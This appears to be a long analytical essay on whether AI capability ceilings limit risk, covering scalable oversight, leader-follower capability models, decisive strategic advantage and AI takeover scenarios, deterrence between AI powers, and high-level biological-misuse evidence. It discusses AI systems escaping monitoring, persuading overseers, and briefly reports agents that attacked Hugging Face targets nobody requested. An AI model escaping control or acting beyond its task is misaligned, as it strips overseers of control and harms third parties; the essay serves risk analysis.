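In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people working with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot or the people alone. But *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Once the AI is clearly better, a person who overrules it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Deferring more often is then sensible, but a reviewer who always defers provides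 no oversight.

There is little experience of solving these problems at scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using debate or similar methods in production, and no known research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

### What people can still decide

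If nobody can check a system's work, a person's approval is no longer evidence that the work is good, but it can still show that the person consents to it. Patients consent to operations they can't evaluate, and a surgeon who operates without asking wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. But a patient's consent means little unless she knows roughly what will happen, can ask someone other than the surgeon, and is free to refuse. If an AI system wrote the only case for its own plan, people would have no one else to ask, and the persuasion experiments suggest that it could easily get their agreement.

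People also have to choose the aims because, as Farrell and Shalizi argue, no amount of computing power can settle how much each aim should count. A sufficiently capable system might predict what people would choose after long reflection, perhaps better than they could themselves. But predicting people's choices doesn't give them a say, and many would reject even a very good decision as illegitimate if nobody had asked them.

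A dispute followed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof even though mathematicians believed it was correct. NPR reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent group to help review and publish new results, but gave it no say in how fast the company pursues them. Checking proofs will get harder for mathematicians as AI improves, but they could judge the pace of the work without understanding the proofs.

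## Whether rival AI systems converge near a shared ceiling

A ceiling shared by every developer would make it harder for one AI system to get far ahead of the rest. However, the leader's advantage before its rivals reach that ceiling may matter more than their eventual parity.

### Two developers, six months apart

Suppose two AI developers follow the same S-shaped logistic curve up to a ceiling. Far below the ceiling, capability grows at a rate of 2 a year, so it doubles about every four months. The follower is always six months behind. When the leader has reached a share x of the ceiling, it is

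$$x+(1-x)\,e^{gL}$$

times as capable as the follower, where g is the growth rate and L is the lag in years. Here gL is 1, so the leader starts out about 2.7 times as capable.

| Leader's capability, as a share of the ceiling | Follower's capability | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.70 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 26.9% | 1.86 | 23.1 |
| 90% | 76.8% | 1.17 | 13.2 |
| 99% | 97.3% | 1.02 | 1.7 |

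The leader takes about four and a half years to get from the first row to the last. It stays six months ahead, but by the end that lead gives it almost no advantage.

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's keeps falling as both approach the ceiling, but the difference between them grows until the leader is about 62% of the way there, then shrinks. A follower that cares about the difference would therefore see its position worsen for years before it improved.

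The leader's advantage never disappears if it is measured by how far each developer falls short of the ceiling. When the leader is 1% short, the follower is 2.7% short. If that shortfall shows up as mistakes, the follower makes 2.7 times as many, whereas at the bottom of the curve the two made mistakes about equally often. The leader could therefore have a large advantage in a contest decided by rare errors, even when the two are nearly equal in capability.

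### When rivals stop at different heights

The example assumes both developers face the same ceiling. If the follower's ceiling were a tenth as high, the leader's advantage would grow from 2.7-fold to tenfold instead of fading.

Rivals may never approach the limits of intelligence itself, which apply to all of them. If they first reach the limit of a method they all use, they would converge there until one of them found a better method and pulled ahead. A leader that reached the limit six months early would have had six more months to search for a better method, but discovery is partly luck, so a follower might find one first. Convergence at such a limit could therefore be temporary, and could even change who leads.

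Countries with equally capable AI systems can also differ in how many they can run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect national power to depend both on how capable a country's AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. If capability is equal, a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI workers. A commentary on their paper, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, likewise predicts that the amount of AI a country can run will become a main source of economic power, even if nobody dominates.

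The follower also has to keep improving to reach the ceiling. It could run out of money, lose its supply of chips, or stop on its government's orders. But it could improve faster than the leader did by copying methods the leader had to invent.

### Whether a lead of months could be enough

The leader in the example starts at 1% of the ceiling and stays more than twice as capable as the follower until it reaches about 42%, just over two years later. If a twofold advantage is enough to stop the follower permanently, the later rows of the table don't apply.

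Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean an advantage great enough for complete world domination, whether or not its holder uses it. According to a 2020 summary of his chapter on the subject in *Superintelligence*, he argues that a machine that became strongly superintelligent months before any other might have enough time to deal with its potential rivals.

*Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 session of Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, included a debate about whether history supports the idea. One participant pointed to the few hundred Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others objected that disease and many local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, later replied that an AI system could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the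 system's advice.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 fits Bostrom's argument less well, because the United States didn't use it to take over the world. Participants disagreed about whether it could have, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing. One noted that a government might refuse a gamble with even odds of supremacy or destruction, while an AI system with a different attitude to risk might accept it.

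Paul Christiano, who later co-invented AI safety via debate, doubted that a small project could outcompete the world without a very rapid change. Another participant had estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a productivity gain of about 10,000-fold to do this. Christiano replied that even this gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of the world's output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought other people were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it seize theirs. The exception he took seriously was a sudden change in what matters that raised a company's share of the world's resources from 0.01% to 90%.

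A ceiling low enough to rule out a thousandfold gain would stop a small team from winning by productivity alone. It would do less to stop a project that started with $100 billion, which would need only a tenfold gain.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He later restated the argument and withdrew part of it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

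He thinks that during the Industrial Revolution, a country with a 30-year technological lead over everyone else could probably have conquered the world. A wooden battle fleet from 1850 would have stood little chance against the steel warships of 1880. If AI brings the same kind of change 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as those 30 years. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology, so one AI project could have a decisive advantage if it kept its lead for a few years.

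He measured leads incorrectly. Suppose a project is 100 ideas ahead and its rivals find 100 ideas a year, so it is one year ahead. If everyone starts finding ideas ten times faster, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of only about five weeks.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If nine tenths of the leader's progress comes from ideas open to everyone, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks a lot.

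In the two-developer example, if growth became ten times faster and the follower stayed six months behind, the leader's early advantage would rise from 2.7-fold to about 22,000-fold. If the lag also shrank tenfold, to 18 days, the advantage would stay at 2.7-fold.

How much progress developers share matters more than how many months separate them today. Kokotajlo thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. He also says that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as AI research, since people and institutions would still work at human speed, but he isn't sure this would be enough to preserve a lead. A company whose own AI systems did nearly all its research in secret would share little progress with its rivals.

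Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, compare the lead with the time it takes to attack or defend. In their model, the first powerful AI system prepares an attack that would permanently disempower its rivals, and the second prepares a defence. One system wins outright if

$$\text{attack time}<\text{lag}+\text{defence time}$$

Suppose the second system is six months behind and needs three months to build its defence. The defence is then ready after nine months, so an attack that takes eight months to prepare succeeds, but one that takes ten is too late. The length of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome, as long as it is the same for both systems.

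The ceiling affects how long an attack would take. If no system below the ceiling could ever disempower its rivals, the attack would take forever and the follower would always have time to defend itself. A low ceiling on weapons design or strategy could therefore protect the follower even if the leader had a large lead in AI research. In every other case, the inequality puts the follower at a disadvantage, because the follower has to make up for its late start before it can defend itself.

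### How different explosions distribute power

A leader can pull far ahead alone only if it has everything it needs to keep improving. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three feedback loops with very different requirements. AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chips. They expect AI to take over the work in that order, which suggests three kinds of intelligence explosion.

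| Explosion | What AI improves | Slowest step today | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software alone | Months to train a new system | 50% | 12 |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to print new chips | 75% | 18 |
| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and the number of chips | Years to build new chip factories | 90% | 23 |

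The last column shows growth in effective computing power. Davidson and colleagues call the numbers very rough, and the probabilities of acceleration don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war.

In a software explosion, power would go to whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms. That would most likely favor the United States, which has most of the computing power and most of the leading developers. A large enough explosion could concentrate power in one country or even one company, whose leaders might then stage a coup.

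An AI-technology explosion would give some of that power to the companies that make chips and chip-making machines, many of them in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, power plants and builders. Davidson and colleagues think it would more likely involve countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, which can expand industry quickly. It would spread power over more countries, but not necessarily more people, since Davidson and colleagues expect authoritarian governments to have some advantage in building fast and saving more.

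A low ceiling on software would therefore make a single winner less likely. The follower would catch up on software, and the leader would need other people's factories to get any further. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and further acceleration has to wait for chips and factories. In another, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting technology speeds up chip-making before software reaches its limit. A six-month lead would be worth far more in the second scenario.

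Rivals might also face different limits on their chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the current kind of chip could improve about a hundredfold, while chips that use close to the minimum energy needed to erase information could be a million times better than today's. A country that got past the limits of current chips could therefore have a ceiling 10,000 times as high as a rival's, even if both had identical software.

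### The leads that exist now

The best public measurements compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on 29 May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

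In April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open model that scored 151.6. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model that scored 159.4. The leading American companies were closer to one another. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1, with overlapping margins of error. If 8 points corresponds to four months, the 3 points between GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark correspond to about six weeks.

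Other measurements suggest wider gaps. Open models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though some of the private results might understate open models' abilities because the companies that host them may run them badly. Companies may also be using better models internally than any they have released, and public benchmarks don't cover those.

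A lag in time also doesn't measure how far a model trails the current leader in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. That matched GPT-5.4, released only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

These figures provide little evidence about where the ceiling is, because the capability gap between developers far below it is almost the same wherever it is. In the two-developer example, the leader is 2.72 times as capable as the follower when the leader is at 0.1% of the ceiling, and 2.70 times as capable when it is at 1%. Real measurements are far too noisy to detect a change that small. A capability gap that kept shrinking while the lag in time stayed the same would be better evidence of a nearby ceiling. Epoch AI's two estimates don't show this, but two averages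 are hardly enough to rule it out.

Rival systems' benchmark scores can also converge when there is no ceiling on AI. Scores on the IKEA test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and no model can score above 100%. As rival models approach that maximum, their scores will converge even if the leader is pulling further ahead in everything the test doesn't measure.

### Racing for the lead

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for racing to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage, and thinks the free world's survival depends on staying ahead of China. Racing makes sense if the ceiling is high, the lead lasts long enough to use, and the winner can control what it builds.

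If AI is only as important as electricity or cars, coming first matters much less. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, from *Astral Codex Ten*, uses the race for electricity as an example. Perhaps Thomas Edison won it, and he got rich, but the balance of power between countries didn't change and every developed country now has electricity. A low, shared ceiling would make AI more like electricity. The winner would get some months of extra profit, and then everyone would have roughly the same technology.

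The shape of the curve also affects how much a developer gives up by pausing for safety tests. If the leader in the two-developer example pauses for six months to test its systems, it loses its whole lead. That lead is a 2% advantage at 99% of the ceiling and a 2.7-fold advantage at 1%, so the temptation to skip the tests is strongest when systems are still far below the ceiling. A developer that doesn't know where the ceiling is can't tell which case it is in.

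### Deterrence between AI powers

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a race to build superintelligence endangers everyone. If a country loses control of its AI, all countries are in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop it before it finishes.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any country that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect rivals to sabotage that bid. Rivals could secretly degrade its training runs, hack its data centres or, at the extreme, bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the leading AI powers are already in this standoff, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep the standoff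 stable, countries would spell out in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

This thinking has precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, which gives some reason to expect restraint but less reason to think the threat of an attack would deter anyone.

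Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on both how fast AI capabilities rise and how high they go. Rivals need time to notice a bid for dominance and sabotage it. They could probably see a full-stack explosion coming, because new power plants and chip factories are hard to hide. A software explosion would be harder to deter, because it could happen inside data centres that look much the same from outside. It is also the kind most likely to produce a single winner, which is the outcome rivals have most reason to fear.

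If all countries were going to meet the same low ceiling, bombing a rival's data centre to stop it from getting there first would achieve little. But governments would act on their beliefs about the ceiling, so one that expected superintelligence could attack a project that was never going to produce it. Better information about rival projects would help whether or not the ceiling is low. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since proposed, in a plan discussed on a Lawfare podcast, that the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to each other to prevent a race.

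### A crowded world of equals

If rivals converge, the world could contain many AI systems of roughly equal ability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this would probably be safer than having one. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing human values. A single system would then give humanity a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas about a tenth of a large number would share human values, and people could also form alliances with some of the others, as small countries do.

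The thought experiment works best if each system's values are independent of the others'. Developers whose systems share a ceiling probably also share training methods, and a flaw in those methods could give nearly every system the same bad values, in which case ten systems would add little variety in values over one.

Many AI systems of equal ability could also fight each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could be a civilian casualty of a long war between them, even if some of the systems were on humanity's side. They regard this as the main danger of such a world, and the danger depends heavily on whether attack is easier than defence.

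Some work on cybersecurity suggests that attack has the advantage when both sides invest little, and that defence may gain it when both invest a lot. Suppose a program has 100 security holes, and attacker and defender each find one at random. There is only a 1% chance that the defender has closed the hole the attacker found. Even if each side finds 99, there is a 99% chance that the attacker has found the one hole the defender missed. But if both find all 100, the attack always fails because the defender has closed every hole.

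There is a ceiling on finding holes in a program that doesn't change. A defender that reaches it has a complete advantage, but if the defender stops just short, the attacker can still be nearly certain to win. Real attackers and defenders tend to find the easy holes first, which helps the defender even before it reaches the ceiling. But companies keep changing their software, and every update can add new holes.

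Other kinds of conflict may have no point at which defence wins. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI that could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which countries rely on to strike back after a nuclear attack. If every country could do this equally well, the world would be less stable, because each would have a reason to strike before its own weapons were found.

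## Different ceilings in promises of benefit and warnings of danger

Anyone who promises that AI will cure most diseases within ten years assumes that it can become far better at biology than people. If the same person calls losing control of AI a fantasy, they seem to assume a high ceiling for the benefits and a low one for the dangers. Others do the reverse. They fear that a superintelligence could invent new weapons within days, yet expect medicine to improve at an ordinary pace because experiments are slow, even though developing weapons also requires experiments.

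In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei complains that many American policymakers seem to see nothing to worry about in rapid AI progress, which he finds absurd given what he expects AI to be able to do. Some readers thought his own earlier essay on AI's benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace*, set the ceiling on AI's abilities too low. One commenter on LessWrong saw no argument that "AI progress will stop at the point of top humans".

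Amodei has written at length about both the benefits and the dangers of AI, so readers can check whether he assumes the same ceiling on intelligence for each. His company also gains if people believe AI will be powerful, whether they expect benefit or harm.

### A century of biology in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person could do through a computer, works 10 to 100 times as fast as people, and runs as millions of copies. He predicts that it would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, including the defeat of most diseases. He expects AI to keep getting smarter after that, but thinks bottlenecks would make the added intelligence matter less to science than people imagine.

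Amodei bases his estimate on the claim that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, arguably drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because talent seems to limit them. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made much earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

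The CRISPR example is good evidence that the right idea was missing. The repeat winners are weaker evidence, because scientists usually find it easier to get money and staff after a famous discovery.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten, even though that pace is at least as fast. He explains that experiments and new instruments involve some unavoidable delay, but many projects can run in parallel. The delay therefore limits progress most in the first year.

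He treats clinical trials in a similar way. Most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. When a treatment works very well, approval can be much faster. The COVID mRNA vaccines took nine months, which he thinks was still too slow.

The LessWrong readers weren't persuaded that these delays would hold. One argued that AI would put more intellectual labour into each obstacle than civilisation has ever put into any topic, so nobody can be confident that an obstacle has no way round it. Others suspected that Amodei was leaving out stranger outcomes so that politicians would take him seriously. He says in a footnote that a tame future is good for society, and that the pace he describes is probably close to the fastest that people could absorb. The essay's modest ceiling may therefore partly reflect how much change he thinks people could cope with.

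### The same AI as a threat

"The Adolescence of Technology" copies its definition of powerful AI from Amodei's earlier essay, so the ceiling is the same, but it gives the bottlenecks much less weight. Amodei imagines 50 million of these geniuses appearing as a new country and writes that the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He answers the objection that the geniuses would have no bodies by saying they could take control of existing robots, design new ones, or work through people they never meet. He gives no timetable for the takeover.

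There is also some tension with his 2024 suspicion that an economy is a bit like a chaotic system, too complex for anyone to manage well from the centre. An AI system that couldn't run an economy might still be able to conquer one, because it would only have to do better than opponents who face the same complexity, not find the best policy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is extrapolating from the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack he fears would require more capable agents than those, but perhaps ones well short of his "country of geniuses". The threat is also nearer because hijacking computers, unlike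 curing diseases, is digital work.

His predicted dates for medical advances have hardly changed. In October 2024 he thought that, if powerful AI came early, these advances could be 7 to 12 years away, or about 2031 to 2036. Counting 5 to 10 years from September 2026 gives the same dates, although he now says AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer. This fits his view that intelligence is not the main limit on medical progress.

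His views on AI that improves AI are harder to reconcile. In 2024 he expected the effect to be smaller than people imagine, but by September 2026 he feared that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI. Both views can be right if extra intelligence helps AI escape control much more than it helps cure diseases. That is plausible, since getting past a monitoring program doesn't require lab experiments, but it needs a separate argument.

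### Other optimists and pessimists

The charge that optimists ignore the danger fits the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen better. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he expects AI to give every child a tireless tutor and every scientist a brilliant collaborator, and to speed up economic growth. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because he thinks AI is code that people own and control, and that it isn't alive and has no goals.

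This argument is about AI's goals, so Andreessen can accept a very high ceiling on intelligence without contradicting himself. But it doesn't address people who want to do harm with AI. Against them, he relies on existing laws and on using AI for defence, which assumes that AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers. The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened the argument about goals, because the agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, and people could clean up afterwards without settling whether the agents were alive.

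Yudkowsky and Soares assume a high ceiling for both benefits and dangers, since they think a superintelligence could do enormous good if anyone knew how to give it the right aims. Aguirre, who would settle for less capable systems, is also consistent, because he thinks most of the benefits can come from AI below the level at which it becomes uncontrollable. He would have to defend that claim for each benefit, since some cures may need more intelligence than others.

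Narayanan and Kapoor reject both utopian and dystopian visions of AI because both treat it as a new species. They expect slow adoption to hold back the benefits and the dangers alike.

### A test for consistency

A reader can check a promise of benefit against a warning of danger by listing, for each, the task, the level of ability it requires, the bottlenecks assumed, and the time allowed. If the ability, bottlenecks or time differ, differences between the tasks should explain why.

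Here is the result for some of Amodei's claims.

| Task | Ability assumed | Bottlenecks allowed for | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure most diseases | Above a Nobel Prize winner, in millions of copies | Experiments, equipment, clinical trials | 5 to 10 years |
| Take over the world | The same | Lack of bodies, which he thinks AI could get round | None given |
| Help an amateur make a known biological weapon | An expert virologist | Skill, patience, motive | Weeks or months for each attempt |
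| Create mirror life | Far above today's AI | Great technical difficulty | Faster than the decades scientists expect |
| Take over the internet | Above the Hugging Face agents | Few, since the work is digital | 6 to 12 months |

Mirror life would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Existing life might be unable to digest them, so in the worst case they could crowd out everything else. Amodei discusses this danger alongside ordinary biological weapons, but it depends on AI having a much higher ceiling. If AI never surpasses a good virologist, the danger from mirror life would be much smaller, while the danger from known pathogens would hardly change.

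The test also helps identify a common bad argument, such as expecting AI to cure Alzheimer's disease in five years while dismissing the risk of engineered viruses because laboratory work is slow. Slow laboratory work would also delay the cure, so anyone who argues this needs another reason to treat the two differently.

### Why danger and benefit might not keep pace

One possible reason is that destroying things is easier than building them. A person can wreck a clock without knowing how to make one. A low ceiling might therefore allow AI to do the easier task but not the harder one. But destruction is far from always easier. Making mirror life would probably be harder than developing many cures, and distributing an existing vaccine saves lives without any new science. Amodei's own examples suggest that mass killing has been difficult so far. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with skilled members,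 killed 14 people by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, but Amodei thinks contagious weapons were beyond its ability.

Medical benefits also require trials and patients' consent, which an attacker can ignore. This difference doesn't depend on the intelligence ceiling, since doctors would have to give even a perfect drug to patients and observe the results. But an attacker who skips testing will often have a weapon that doesn't work, so ignoring the rules most helps attackers who can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing.

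Amodei points out that the motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". If 1,000 people a year tried to make a biological weapon and each had a 0.1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. If AI doubled each person's chance, this would rise to 86%. With only ten people, the same doubling would raise it from 1% to 2%. The danger depends on how many people try and how much AI helps each of them, so it doesn't require a high ceiling on intelligence.

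A cure, like an attack, needs only one success, because once a laboratory has found it, others can copy it. But defenders have to stop every attack, and drug developers have no comparable task.

How many people would try is very uncertain. Amodei thinks the best objection to his fears is that most disturbed people would lack the patience for a project lasting months, even with AI guiding them. He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he doesn't want to rely on that. Terrorist groups have sometimes spent years on their plans.

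Defenders can prepare before anyone attacks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. How much a higher ceiling helps defenders depends on the field. In cybersecurity, both sides do mostly digital work, and Amodei has some hope that defence could keep up if people invest in it. In biology, a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it, make a vaccine and deliver it to millions of people. More intelligence could speed up vaccine design but would help less with delivery. Air purifiers installed beforehand avoid some of this delay and work just as well if the ceiling is low.

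### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on how much AI helps untrained people in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

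Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference could be due to chance. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish.

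So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both how often novices would succeed on their own and how much AI would help them.

Amodei writes that, as of mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The range that Hong and colleagues found includes doubling but not tripling, though the comparison is rough because Anthropic may have measured different tasks. Even a 1.4-fold improvement isn't very reassuring if many people try, since in the example with 1,000 attackers it would raise the chance of at least one success from 63% to 75%.

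The trial also shows how hard it can be to separate lack of intelligence from other bottlenecks. When participants had to choose pieces of DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences, which a more capable model might get right. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video teaches manual skills better than text. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the AI to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models have improved and people are getting better at using them. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

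These results count against some promises as well as some fears. Gene therapies use the same kind of virus to carry genes into patients' cells, so an amateur trying to make a treatment with AI's help would have met the same difficulties as one trying to make a weapon.

Professional scientists may gain much more. Hong and colleagues note that AI has sped up trained researchers in other work, and suggest that experts are better at spotting wrong answers and knowing what to ask next. Most cures will probably come from such researchers, but governments that want biological weapons can employ trained researchers too. Anyone who expects cures because AI has helped experts should therefore expect it to help those governments as well.

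## Why people who agree on the physics disagree on strategy

Two people can accept every physical limit on computation and still want opposite policies on AI. An engineer can use Landauer's principle to calculate how many operations a power station could support, but not how many it would take to persuade a finance minister of something, or whether any number would be enough.

Physics partly supports the first link in the risk argument, that there is room above human level, because it allows machines that compute far more than a brain. But it doesn't settle how much the extra computing would help with a given task. The other four links depend on questions that physical limits don't answer: how quickly AI research yields results, how much a clever plan can achieve without factories or soldiers, how good the barriers are, and how fast rivals copy one another.

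### Modest disagreements, multiplied

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist both accept the first link. They then each estimate how likely every later link is, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Link | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| AI crosses the room above human level quickly | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Capability turns into power | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| People cannot contain or check the system | 0.8 | 0.2 |
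| One system gets far ahead of the rest | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| All four | 40% | 0.4% |

The bottom row is the chance that a single AI system will be able to overpower humanity. It doesn't cover whether the system would try to, which is a question about alignment. The two analysts differ by at most a factor of four on any one link, but their totals differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Multiplying probabilities like this works only if each link is estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Estimating each link by itself is a well-known and easy mistake. The links share causes, and the height of the ceiling is an obvious one. If AI can be far better than people at strategy, it is more likely both to gain power and to get past its safeguards.

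Suppose the optimist forgot to account for the dependence between the links and arrived at the four figures as follows. There is a 20% chance that headroom is large in all the tasks that matter. If it is, the first two links in the table each have a 90% chance of holding and the last two each have an 80% chance. If it isn't, the chances are 15% for each of the first two and 5% for each of the last two. Averaged over both cases, these come to 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. But the chance that all four links hold together is about 10%, nearly 30 times what the optimist got by multiplying the four averages.

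The answer also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. The pessimist gives 0.8 to the claim that people cannot contain or check the system. That claim could be split into three: nobody notices what the system is doing, nobody can switch it off in time, and nobody can repair the damage. Someone who finds each part fairly likely and gives it 0.8 gets 0.51 for the whole claim. To get 0.8 for the whole, they would have to give each part about 0.93, and few people have much feel for the difference between 0.8 and 0.93. Splitting a claim can also make safety look unlikely. If a good outcome requires a company to notice a fault, admit it, fix it, and get its rivals to fix theirs, then giving each step 0.8 makes the chance of that outcome 41%.

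The product also covers only one route to disaster. The slow route that Grace describes, in which AI systems gradually accumulate resources, needs neither a fast takeoff nor a single leader. If the optimist removes those two links and keeps the other figures, the estimate rises from 0.4% to 6%. That is probably a little too high, because a slow takeoff would give people longer to improve their barriers. Estimates of this kind are much more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding how worried either should be.

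### Eight weeks of organised argument

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found that AI experts thought extinction from AI much more likely than superforecasters did, and that neither group persuaded the other much. In April and May 2023, the institute tested whether further debate could narrow the disagreement. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

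The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had eleven domain experts. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and discussing, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In the project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

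| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (before the project) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (after the project) | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

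Both groups were nearly sure that AI would pass human level this century, so their views on that can't explain the 200-fold difference in their risk estimates. They disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond people in every relevant domain, which is closer to the question of the ceiling. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every living person would stay difficult, and how well society would respond.

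The two groups were much closer over a thousand years, though "severe harm" there included outcomes milder than extinction, such as the loss of half the population. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which matters a great deal for strategy because someone who expects people to stay in charge until 2450 can leave most of the work to institutions that don't exist yet.

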